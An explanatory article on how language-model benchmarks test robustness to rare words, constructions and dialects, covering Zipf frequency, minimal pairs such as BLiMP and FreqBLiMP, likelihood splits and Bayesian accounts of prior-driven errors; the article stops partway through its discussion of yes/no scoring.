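# Robustness of language models to rare linguistic features, and the benchmarks that test it

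## Rare linguistic features and how rarity is measured

Most readers of English easily understand "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", although *sneeze* rarely takes an object and few people will have seen the sentence before. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus, to predict what comes next. A small number of words and sentence patterns make up most of that text, while most words and patterns appear rarely. Researchers who study robustness to rare linguistic features examine whether a model that handles common language well can also handle words, patterns, dialects and languages it has rarely seen. To do this, they need a way to tell whether a model has understood a sentence like the one about the cappuccino.

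One way to test whether a model understands such a sentence is to ask it what happened. Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena*, collected 765 sentences of this type and asked models whether the object (here, the foam) was moving. They then replaced the verb with *throw*, which always implies motion, and asked again. A model that understood the sentence should answer yes both times. GPT-4 did so for 57 per cent of the sentences, and the best model they tried, a version of Mixtral 8x7B, for about 70 per cent. These models are old, and the scores are hard to interpret. For 32 per cent of the sentences, GPT-4 denied that anything was moving even when the verb was *throw*, which suggests that it had more trouble with the question than with the unusual use of the verb. For only 11 per cent did it answer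 no for the original verb and yes for *throw*, the pattern that would indicate trouble with the unusual use itself. And because every sentence in the collection described motion, a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent.

Translation can reveal that a model has misread a sentence, without asking it any questions. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) reports that the translation service DeepL translated "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" into German, Italian and Turkish sentences that meant roughly "She sneezed her cappuccino's foam", which leaves out that the foam left the cup.

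### Next-token prediction and sentence probability

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are often split into several. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, since many words could follow a word like *The*. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, illustrate prediction with the sequence ABA. The model has to predict A from nothing, then B given A, then A given AB, and finally that the sequence ends. After each training example, a small adjustment to the model's parameters makes it slightly better at that example. Rare patterns prompt far fewer of these adjustments than common ones, which is the basic reason to suspect that rarity might matter.

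Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence. The products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a sentence *s* with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the sentence log probability is

LP(s) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Suppose a three-token sentence has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0005, and their natural logarithms (−2.30, −4.61 and −0.69) add up to −7.60. A fourth token could only lower the total or, if it were certain, leave it unchanged, so long sentences score worse than short ones whatever their quality. A rare word also lowers the total, though it does nothing to make a sentence ungrammatical.

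### The Zipf scale

Word frequencies span such a wide range that a logarithmic scale suits them better than raw counts. Speer's *wordfreq*, a free software library with frequency estimates for more than 40 languages, uses the Zipf scale, which the psychologist Marc Brysbaert proposed. A word's Zipf frequency is the base-10 logarithm of the number of times it occurs per billion words. In Speer's English data, the spelling *cafe* occurs 12,300 times per billion words, which gives it a Zipf frequency of 4.09. The accented spelling *café* occurs 5,620 times per billion, which gives 3.75.

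Each one-point increase on the Zipf scale is a tenfold increase in word frequency, and a value of 3 means one occurrence per million words. *The*, at 7.73, accounts for about one English word in 19. *Frequency*, at 4.36, occurs about 23 times per million words, and *zipf*, at 1.49, about 31 times per billion. According to ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4*, an early release note for the wordfreq library, some 30,000 English words occur at least once per million. *Almanac* and *giraffes* are slightly less common than that, while *polychora* occurs only a few times per billion.

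### Constructions and other kinds of rarity

The words in the cappuccino sentence are all familiar, so word frequency cannot be the main reason it is unusual. Linguists describe it using the idea of a construction. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) defines a construction as a learned association between a formal pattern and a range of related functions. This includes single words, idioms such as "jump the shark", patterns with open slots such as "X is the new Y", and fully abstract sentence frames. The cappuccino sentence is an example of the caused-motion construction, in which a subject, a verb, an object and a phrase giving a path together mean that the subject makes the object move along that path. The sense of motion comes from the construction, since no dictionary lists "to move something by sneezing" under *sneeze*.

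Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg go further and argue that a language is a vast network of such pairings rather than a set of general rules. One can use the term without accepting that, but their view is a useful warning that a rare construction is related to others. They cite an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every instance of one rare construction from a model's training data, and the model still learned something about it from similar patterns. A low count is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail.

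Rarity takes several other forms, and they do not always go together:

- **Rare combinations of common parts.** *Owl* and *flavored* are both familiar words, but *owl-flavored* is not.
- **Deep nesting.** "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived on Friday" places one clause inside another inside a third. Each step is ordinary English grammar, but writers seldom take it twice in a row.
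- **Non-standard varieties.** "The car needs washed" is normal in Scotland and in parts of Pennsylvania. It is rare only relative to the mass of standard English in a corpus.
- **Languages with little text.** Here almost everything is rare, including the basic grammar. Speer's library has no word list for Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, for want of data.

Changing one kind of rarity often changes another. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated test sentences from words in different frequency bands and looked up pairs such as a verb and its object in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The corpus lacked 17.7 per cent of the pairs from sentences with common words and 86.3 per cent of those from sentences with the rarest words. If a model does worse on the sentences with the rarest words, the raw scores cannot show whether the unfamiliar words or the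 unfamiliar pairings caused the drop.

### Three measures of rarity

The easiest measure is an outside frequency list such as Speer's. It is free, works for any model, and draws on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, Speer drops the sources with the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest, because any single source has its own quirks. In Google Books alone, according to ConceptNet's *wordfreq*, the heart drug "propranolol" appears to be ten times as common as "lol".

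However, the list does not describe the text that a particular model learned from. Speer's data stop at about 2021, and the developers of most leading models do not publish their training text. The list still seems to be a serviceable approximation for English words. White and Arase found that all seven base models they tested (models that were only pretrained, not trained further to follow instructions) assigned steadily lower probability per word as Zipf frequency fell. The list is much less useful for other kinds of rarity. Speer warns that the library badly overestimates the frequency of unusual combinations, and it gives *owl-flavored* a Zipf frequency of 3.3, or about two occurrences per million words. For languages such as Icelandic and Vietnamese, the list stops at one occurrence per million, so it cannot distinguish a fairly rare word from an extremely rare one. The list also contains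 only words, so it cannot measure how rare a construction is.

When a developer has released the pretraining corpus, researchers can count occurrences in the model's own data. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes the usual tool, a search engine that covers up to five trillion tokens. The engine uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows. This sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them just by finding the first and last.

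These counts include only exact matches. *Counting Clues* (2025) searched for four versions of every term because a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and hence the count. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a study of repeated sentences in training data, notes that a curly quotation mark or a shifted line break is enough to hide a match. The index for the OLMo 2 models also omits the last stage of their pretraining. For both reasons, the count for a particular sentence is a minimum.

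The engine can overcount a construction, because it matches strings and a string may have several uses. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) checked samples of matches for three relatives of "let alone", including "never mind", and found that only 31 to 44 per cent were the intended construction. Caused motion is even harder to count, since it has no fixed words to search for. "I would take that into account" has the same structure as the cappuccino sentence but doesn't describe motion. Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze first used a grammatical parser to find Reddit sentences with the right structure, then had GPT-3.5 classify 20,408 of them. GPT-3.5 marked 1,303 as caused motion, and a manual check confirmed 632. The same procedure had missed about half of the true cases in an earlier trial, so it gives only a rough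 idea of how rare the construction is.

The remaining option is to define rarity by the model's own probabilities. These are available for any sentence in any open-weight model, and they reflect everything the model has learned. But using them to explain the model's errors is circular. If a model handles low-probability sentences badly, the low probabilities and the errors may both come from the same gap in what it learned, in which case the finding is not evidence of how often the sentences occurred in its training data. Length, implausibility and bad grammar can also lower a sentence's probability. Further training also makes probability harder to interpret. White and Arase found that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 favoured the grammatical sentence in a pair only 58.9 per cent of the time when they measured its preference by sentence probability, but 88.3 per cent of the time when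 they asked it about each sentence in words.

A fair test should define rarity independently of the model, from a list or a corpus count, and use the model's probabilities only to measure the result.

### Minimal pairs and inference

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not. Comparing their probabilities cancels most of what distorts them. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated the best-known collection, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), from templates. It has 67 sets, or paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each, and each paradigm isolates one contrast in English grammar. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model scores a point if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher log probability. *Cats* and *Tim* appear in both sentences, so a rarer noun would tend to lower both log probabilities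 and could still leave the preference unchanged.

Twenty people judged a sample of pairs from every paradigm, and the majority judgement matched the intended answer 96.4 per cent of the time. Individuals agreed with the intended answer 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-2, the best model at the time. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already conceded that a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but argued that its partner is equally odd, so the comparison is still valid. This reply addresses the implausibility better than the lack of variety. The original benchmark is also of limited use for studying rare words, because its nouns, verbs and adjectives have a median Zipf frequency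 of 4.26, according to White and Arase, which is close to that of the word *frequency*.

Pairs of this kind also test form rather than meaning. A model could rate the cappuccino sentence as good English and still misunderstand where the foam went. Natural language inference tests meaning by having the model judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", "The foam moved" is an entailment, "The foam stayed where it was" is a contradiction, and "The cappuccino was cold" is neutral. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) applies this method to constructions.

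Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg think the task oversimplifies understanding. Someone who hears "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed" will rarely call it a contradiction, and will more likely suppose that the doctors disagree, or that the boy is sad but not ill. A model that reads this charitably could lose marks. The objection is strongest for loose, conversational material and much weaker for a question about where some foam went.

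Small models also often fail to understand the labels, so Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, turn the inference into a minimal pair. For example, after a sentence in which one person pulls another out of the water, the model compares two continuations that differ only in who "got moved". The majority of human judges chose the intended continuation for 96.65 per cent of a sample of these items. GPT-5 correctly interpreted most of the nine constructions tested, which include caused motion, while open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. These results are not fully comparable, because Oba and Sugawara had no access to GPT-5's probabilities and had to estimate its preferences by prompting.

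## How a test with rare structures differs from an ordinary test

Most tests of language models are in-distribution tests. Their items come from the same kind of source as the model's training text, so common and rare features appear in about the same proportions in both. An outlier-inclusive test deliberately includes enough examples of rare features for researchers to measure performance on them separately. The distinction matters because an overall score weights each feature by how often it occurs, so rare features barely affect it.

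Suppose a test has 10,000 items, 50 of which contain a rare construction. Two models both get 95 per cent of the common items right. The first gets 55 per cent of the rare items right, and the second gets 90 per cent. Their overall scores are:

- First model: (9,950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.55) / 10,000 = 94.8 per cent
- Second model: (9,950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.90) / 10,000 = 95.0 per cent

Each score has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is how much it would typically vary with a different random draw of 10,000 items. The two models' scores differ by slightly less than that, so nobody could tell from the totals that the first model fails on nearly half of the rare items.

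Scoring the 50 rare items separately would expose the problem here, because a 35-point difference is large enough to detect with so few items. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 90 per cent versus 85 per cent, with reasonable confidence takes about 350 rare items per model, and a random sample would need about 70,000 items to include that many. Scoring rare items separately also requires knowing which items are rare.

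Failing on one item in 200 can be more serious than it sounds. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) point out in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* that individually improbable sentences together make up a significant share of a language. If a model has the same trouble with hundreds of different rare constructions, its users will often run into one of them.

### Four ways to include rare structures

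Researchers have four main ways to get more rare features into a test. They can re-split an existing dataset to put its unusual items in the test set. They can keep a set of sentence templates and resample the vocabulary, as White and Arase did in *FreqBLiMP*. They can write or collect items around one rare structure, as Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze did for sentences like the one about the cappuccino. Or they can alter the items of an existing test, as the benchmark FLUKE does.

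Re-splitting takes the least work, since it needs no new items. In the best-known example, *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) used GPT-2 to compute the log probability of every sentence in a dataset, put the least probable sentences in the test set, and trained models on the rest. One of their datasets was Spider, which pairs English questions with the database queries that answer them. T5-base got 78.6 per cent of the queries right with a random split and 66.0 per cent when the test set held the least probable questions. Its error rate therefore rose by 59 per cent, from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent.

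The relative increase in error was 93 per cent on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and 33 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. A modest effect can look dramatic in relative terms when the starting error is low. The 33 per cent increase on BoolQ corresponds to a drop in accuracy of about five points.

Improbable sentences also differ from probable ones in ways that have little to do with rarity, such as tending to be longer. When Godbole and Jia picked the least probable questions within each length group, T5-base scored 71.3 per cent on Spider, so length accounted for about 5 of the 12.6 points it had lost. On SNLI, the same control made the test slightly harder, which suggests that length was not the problem there.

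A second possible explanation is that the items are harder. In a version of the split that used GPT-2 without fine-tuning it on Spider, 25 per cent of the items were rated "extra hard" in Spider, compared with 16 per cent under a random split. T5-base scored 64.8 per cent on this version, down from 80.6 per cent on the random split. Godbole and Jia calculated that it would have scored 77.2 per cent if it had met more hard items but done as well as before at each difficulty level, so the ratings explain only a small part of the fall.

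They also ran the experiment in reverse, training models on the improbable sentences and testing them on the probable ones. Accuracy on Spider rose to 83.9 per cent, above the score on the random split. This shows that a mismatch between training and test data doesn't always hurt performance. It doesn't fully separate rarity from difficulty, though, because the probable sentences may have been easier.

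The method is now mainly of historical interest. Godbole and Jia could control what their models learned about each task because they trained them on one part of the dataset and tested them on the other. A current model has usually already been trained on trillions of tokens, and moving a question from one part of a dataset to the other does not change what was in that training data.

### Why rarity should affect accuracy

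One reason to expect trouble with rare features is that they prompt fewer adjustments during training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give another, which applies even to tasks with a single correct answer. They start from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output given an input to two other quantities:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

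The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the output fits the input. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input.

Their main example is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so the likelihood is zero for every other candidate and the prior should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some likelihood to wrong answers, and the prior can then change which answer it chooses.

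In rot-13, *bjy* stands for *owl* and *bja* stands for *own*. Suppose a model has decoded all but the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their *bjy*?" In this example, with invented numbers, the model assigns a likelihood of 0.9 to *owl* and 0.01 to *own*, but *own* is a thousand times as probable as *owl* at the end of this sentence. Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for *owl*, the correct word, and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for *own*. GPT-4 did decode this sentence with *own* at the end. It also turned *otters* into *others* and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

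McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it calculated a likelihood and a prior, but they don't claim that a language model actually does so. They also claim only that improbable answers should be harder than probable ones, not impossible.

The test of this prediction used 100 sentences from a news site as the high-probability set. The medium-probability set contained the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens and kept the sentence grammatical. The low-probability set was the medium-probability set with all but the first and last words of each sentence shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. The coded messages were about equally improbable in each set, which suggests that the difference came from the probability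 of the answers.

The comparison between 51 and 13 per cent is less relevant to rare constructions than it may look, because shuffled sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" are ungrammatical rather than rare. The sentences with *owl* and *otters* are closer to rare constructions, since each is grammatical and differs from an ordinary sentence by one unlikely word. On these, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

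The prior can also inflate scores on common items. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites GPT-4's results at counting the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. Counting to 30 is no easier than counting to 29, so the gap is presumably due to 30 being the more common number in text. If GPT-4 tended to answer 30 whenever it was unsure, this would have raised its score on lists of 30 letters and lowered it on lists of 29, and the 97 per cent would overstate how well it could count.

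Language models do worse on rare tasks as well as on rare answers. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. To check whether sorting in reverse is simply harder, McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending and 80 per cent on descending. This is good evidence that reversal alone did not cause the drop with words, although words and numbers differ in other ways.

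### Later models and competing explanations

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. It decoded 92 per cent of the messages in the most probable group and 47 per cent in the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both groups, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy had less room to fall, since it decoded only about half of the most probable messages correctly.

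Accuracy close to 100 per cent can also hide a difference between the common and rare versions of a task. The o1-preview model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 per cent, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. It sorted the original lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, and did clearly better in alphabetical order only when every word on the list began with *i*.

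Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a similar cipher test on GPT-4o in December 2024, comparing texts made of real words with texts made of nonsense words. With a shift of three letters, GPT-4o decoded 100 per cent of the real texts and 28 per cent of the nonsense ones. With a shift of six, the scores were 80 and 40 per cent. There were only 25 texts of each kind, so each text changes a score by four percentage points.

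Musawi and Lu also found that GPT-4o could write out the cipher correctly and still fail to apply it. When they had it write a table matching each letter to its replacement, nearly all of its tables were in a usable format, and every usable table was correct. But with this instruction and a shift of three, it got 80 per cent of the real texts and 6 per cent of the nonsense texts right, counting encoding and decoding together. They suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. The Bayesian account would predict the same result, and so might tokenisation, because nonsense words usually break into more pieces than real ones.

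GPT-4o and o1-preview are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. Some newer research is relevant to why models fail. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and had them infer which shift had produced each one. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so a model without a prior would favour none of the 26 options. All three models favoured some shifts over others, and each had its own pattern. This supports the idea that models have a prior that shows up when evidence is missing, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that prior overrides good evidence.

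Models can fail at a simple task with one correct answer for reasons other than rarity. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often made mistakes when copying long strings. In one experiment, the researchers repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 characters long, then changed some characters at random. The models copied the string less accurately when more of the repetition survived. A repetitive string is, if anything, easier to predict than an irregular one, so a preference for probable text doesn't readily explain this result. Wen and colleagues think that the models find their place by looking for matching text nearby, and that repetition gives them too many matches.

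The prior is also different from a model's confidence in its answer, which is P(output | input), the left-hand side of the formula. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied confidence in Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters. Within most datasets, answers that a model gave higher probability were more often correct. But among answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently better, and changing the settings to produce more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy. Low confidence may therefore help identify questions that are hard for a model, but it cannot show that rarity made them hard.

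### How models estimate the probability of rare sequences

The Bayesian account concerns what a model does with its probabilities. Whether those probabilities are accurate for rare sentences is a separate matter, and a difficult one to check, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun and colleagues got around this by creating an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the language, so that they could calculate the true probability of any sentence exactly. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and measured the error on others:

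error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

Here p_L is the true probability of the sentence x and p_M is the new model's estimate. A negative error means the model underestimated the sentence's probability.

The new models underestimated the probability of most sentences, and their errors were larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is expected, because the average error of any imperfect model on sentences drawn from the language itself must mathematically be negative. The larger errors on rarer sentences are more informative. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the errors, but the improvement then levelled off, and the rarest sentences remained the worst estimated.

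Since probabilities must add up to one, a model that gives some sequences too little probability must give others too much. LeBrun and colleagues found some of the excess by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in sentences, step by step. After enough changes, the model overestimated the probability of the resulting strings, which were mostly not sentences, even though it had underestimated the probability of rare but well-formed sentences.

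These errors cause failure on a minimal pair only if they are large enough to reverse which sentence gets the higher probability. If the true log probabilities of a rare sentence and its ungrammatical partner are −60 and −70, a model that estimates them at −64 and −68 has misjudged both but still ranks the grammatical sentence higher. The models tested were small by current standards, and the language came from a model of the same type, so large models of English may not make errors of the same size.

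### What a score must show

A model's robustness gap is its accuracy on common items minus its accuracy on matched rare items, in percentage points. A resilient model has a small gap, but so does a model that fails on both kinds of item. In Musawi and Lu's cipher test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got none of the real or nonsense texts right, so its gap was zero. A useful report therefore gives both accuracies as well as the gap.

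People find some rare sentences hard too, so the model's drop in score should be compared with theirs. If people lose as many points as the model does, the rare items may just be difficult or unclear. Godbole and Jia made this comparison on the part of SNLI that five people had labelled. The table shows how many points people and a model called ELECTRA-large lost on four versions of the improbable test set, compared with a random one.

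| Version of the improbable test set | Points lost by people | Points lost by ELECTRA-large | Model's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, length controlled | 4.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning, length controlled | 2.3 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

In the first row, the model loses 8.4 points and humans lose more than half as much. The model's extra loss is larger when length is controlled and smallest in the third row, where it is too close to the ordinary variation between random splits to mean much. These differences are not strictly robustness gaps, because the probable and improbable items are different sentences about different things.

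Matching common and rare items removes many of the other differences between them. Ideally, the two versions of an item differ only in the rare feature and have the same length, answer and required reasoning. Plausibility is the hardest property to hold constant. "A bridge of their owl" contains no rare word, but it describes something so odd that a human reader might also assume a misprint. A model that corrects the phrase gets the item wrong, though the same correction would often be helpful elsewhere. An item that tests a rare construction should therefore describe an event no stranger than the one in its common counterpart.

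Ambiguous cases need human judgements, and the way researchers use those judgements can distort the comparison. Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023), in *JCoLA*, collected Japanese sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The simpler sentences came from textbooks and handbooks, and the more complex ones from journal articles. Several models beat individual people on the textbook sentences, but none did on the journal sentences, which looks like a weakness in the models with unusual grammar.

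However, Someya and colleagues had removed 380 of the 1,751 journal sentences because most of their human judges disagreed with the linguists. They did not filter the textbook sentences. The majority judgement therefore matched the linguists' label for all the remaining journal sentences but for only 79.5 per cent of a sample from the textbooks, which makes it look as if people found the complex journal sentences easier. Removing disputed sentences is reasonable, but a fair comparison requires removing them from both sets.

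A model can also get rare items right for the wrong reasons. In natural language inference, the answer should depend on both sentences. But when Godbole and Jia trained a model on the second sentence alone, it picked the right answer out of three for 70.2 per cent of a random SNLI test set and 64.6 per cent of the improbable one. Evidently, the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer, even when that sentence is improbable. On a test built from such items, a model that had learned to use these clues could show only a small gap between ordinary and rare items.

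Many researchers try to catch such shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, usually a dataset for the same task from a different source. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for question answering. Their models had learned to pick out answers from passages in a dataset called SQuAD. The researchers examined five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each one, they split the SQuAD test items by whether the shortcut could solve them, and measured how much lower accuracy was on the items it couldn't solve.

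They then ranked the models by their reliance on shortcuts and, separately, by their accuracy on each of five other datasets. If the other datasets exposed shortcuts, the rankings should agree. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was only 0.09 for NaturalQuestions and 0.25 for SearchQA, well below the 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test, which came from the same source as the training data. It was 0.75 or higher for the other three datasets.

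One likely reason is that the datasets share their shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA or SearchQA, those models relied on the shortcuts about five times as heavily as one trained on SQuAD. But a dataset that encourages shortcuts can still be good at detecting them, since TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking. The study covers only a handful of known shortcuts in fairly small models built for one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The results are still a good reason not to treat a dataset as a test of robustness merely because it comes from a new source. That source may not contain more rare structures than the old one, so they have to be counted.

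## Rare words in ordinary grammar: FreqBLiMP and LongTail-Swap

The words in a minimal pair can change while the grammatical contrast stays the same. A model that prefers "Victoria finds this book" to "Victoria finds these book" should also prefer "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" to "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". Two benchmarks use this to test models on rare words. FreqBLiMP, from September 2026, takes its word frequencies from Speer's list, while LongTail-Swap, from 2025, counts words in the tested models' training text.

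### Building FreqBLiMP

White and Arase kept all 67 paradigms of the original BLiMP and generated three versions, each with 1,000 new pairs per paradigm, or 67,000 in all. Each version draws its nouns, verbs and adjectives from a different window of the Zipf scale.

| Word set | Zipf window | Occurrences per million words | Median Zipf frequency | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 316 | 4.05 | 6,304 |
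| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 | 2.85 | 10,583 |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | 0.016 to 0.16 | 1.85 | 15,111 |

The median word in the very rare set is about 160 times less frequent than the median word in the common set. Function words such as *this* and *by* and names such as *Irene* are exempt from the frequency windows. The check applies to the exact form in the sentence, so *walks* and *walking* must each fall inside the window.

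The original BLiMP uses only 2,607 different words in these positions, too few to fill the lower windows. White and Arase added words from Open English WordNet, a lexical database, and labelled them with the properties that the templates need. Noun properties include whether the word is countable, whether it names a living thing and, for people, which gender it implies. The main verb property is what kind of object the verb takes, if any. Filters removed acronyms, hyphenated words, names, offensive terms and nouns whose senses were too different from one another.

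Some constructions allow only certain verbs or adjectives, so White and Arase compiled lists of these by hand. A few lists had too few rare words. For example, few English adjectives fit the pattern "He is tough to work with", so the program often had to use more common ones. Scores for such paradigms are therefore weak evidence about rarity. In one of them, only 10.5 per cent of the acceptable sentences in the very rare set have a key adjective in the window.

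The passive shows how a contrast changes from set to set:

- **Common:** "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene", paired with "Andrea isn't responded by Irene"
- **Rare:** "All fitters are lauded by most laymen", paired with "All fitters are toiled by most laymen"
- **Very rare:** "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman", paired with "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman"

The same rule applies each time: a verb can form this kind of passive only if it takes an object, so *avoid*, *laud* and *lug* can, but *respond*, *toil* and *loll* cannot. The rest of the sentence also changes because the program generates each set independently, so it is meaningful to compare sets of sentences but not single sentences.

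White and Arase's *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* had used a simpler method in March 2026, swapping new words into existing BLiMP sentences. "Irene hired that man", for example, became "Irene revitalized that procurator". Swapping in other common words lowered the four models' scores by 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, and using very rare words instead lowered them by only another 0.4 to 2.2. Most of the drop therefore came from the swapping itself, which often produced unnatural sentences. Generating whole pairs from templates reduced this problem but did not remove it. Six of the seven base models in the September study still scored lower on the new common-word pairs than on the original BLiMP, with a median drop of 1.6 points across all seven. The fairest test of rarity is therefore to compare the new sets with one another.

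### Lower probability, nearly the same preference

The average log probability per word was 2.58 lower for the least frequent words than for the most frequent, a factor of about 13 in probability, but accuracy barely changed. Measured by sentence probability, the seven base models scored between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 2.6 points (Gemma-4-31B) lower on the very rare set than on the common one. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost less accuracy than the 8-billion one, but the larger Qwen and Gemma models lost more than the smaller ones.

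Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer an explanation for this combination. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message and how likely they are to express it without a mistake. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small chance of a mistake, and K the number of different mistakes someone could make. Ignoring other messages that the writer might have intended, a sentence and a version of it with one mistake have these approximate probabilities:

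P(acceptable) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(unacceptable) ≈ ε × (1 − ε) / K × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, because P(m) cancels. If ε were 0.01 and K were 10, the acceptable sentence would be 1,000 times as probable as its partner, whether it was about a book or a reformist. Rare words make the message less probable, which lowers the probability of both sentences by the same factor.

Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, though generally less closely when the sentences differed more in meaning. The cancellation also fails if the unacceptable sentence suggests a more likely message. For example, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

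This matters for FreqBLiMP because some of its pairs are more closely matched than others. "This reformist" and "these reformist" suggest nearly the same message, but *lugged* and *lolled* are different verbs, so sentence probability partly reflects which verb better suits a gasman.

### Scoring by probability and by yes/no question

White and Arase also scored every pair by showing the models each sentence separately and asking for a yes or no answer on whether it is grammatically acceptable. A sentence's score is the probability of *Yes* as the next token, divided by the combined probability of *Yes* and *No*. The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher score.

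Suppose the acceptable sentence gets 0.60 for *Yes* and 0.20 for *No*, and the unacceptable one gets 0.50 and 0.30. The scores are 0.75 and 0.63, so the model gets the pair right, even though its more probable answer is *Yes* both times. This is common in base models. On the very rare set, the average difference between the two scores was 0.06 for the base version of Gemma-4-31B and 0.44 for the instruction-tuned version. High accuracy by this method doesn't mean a base model would give useful answers about grammar.

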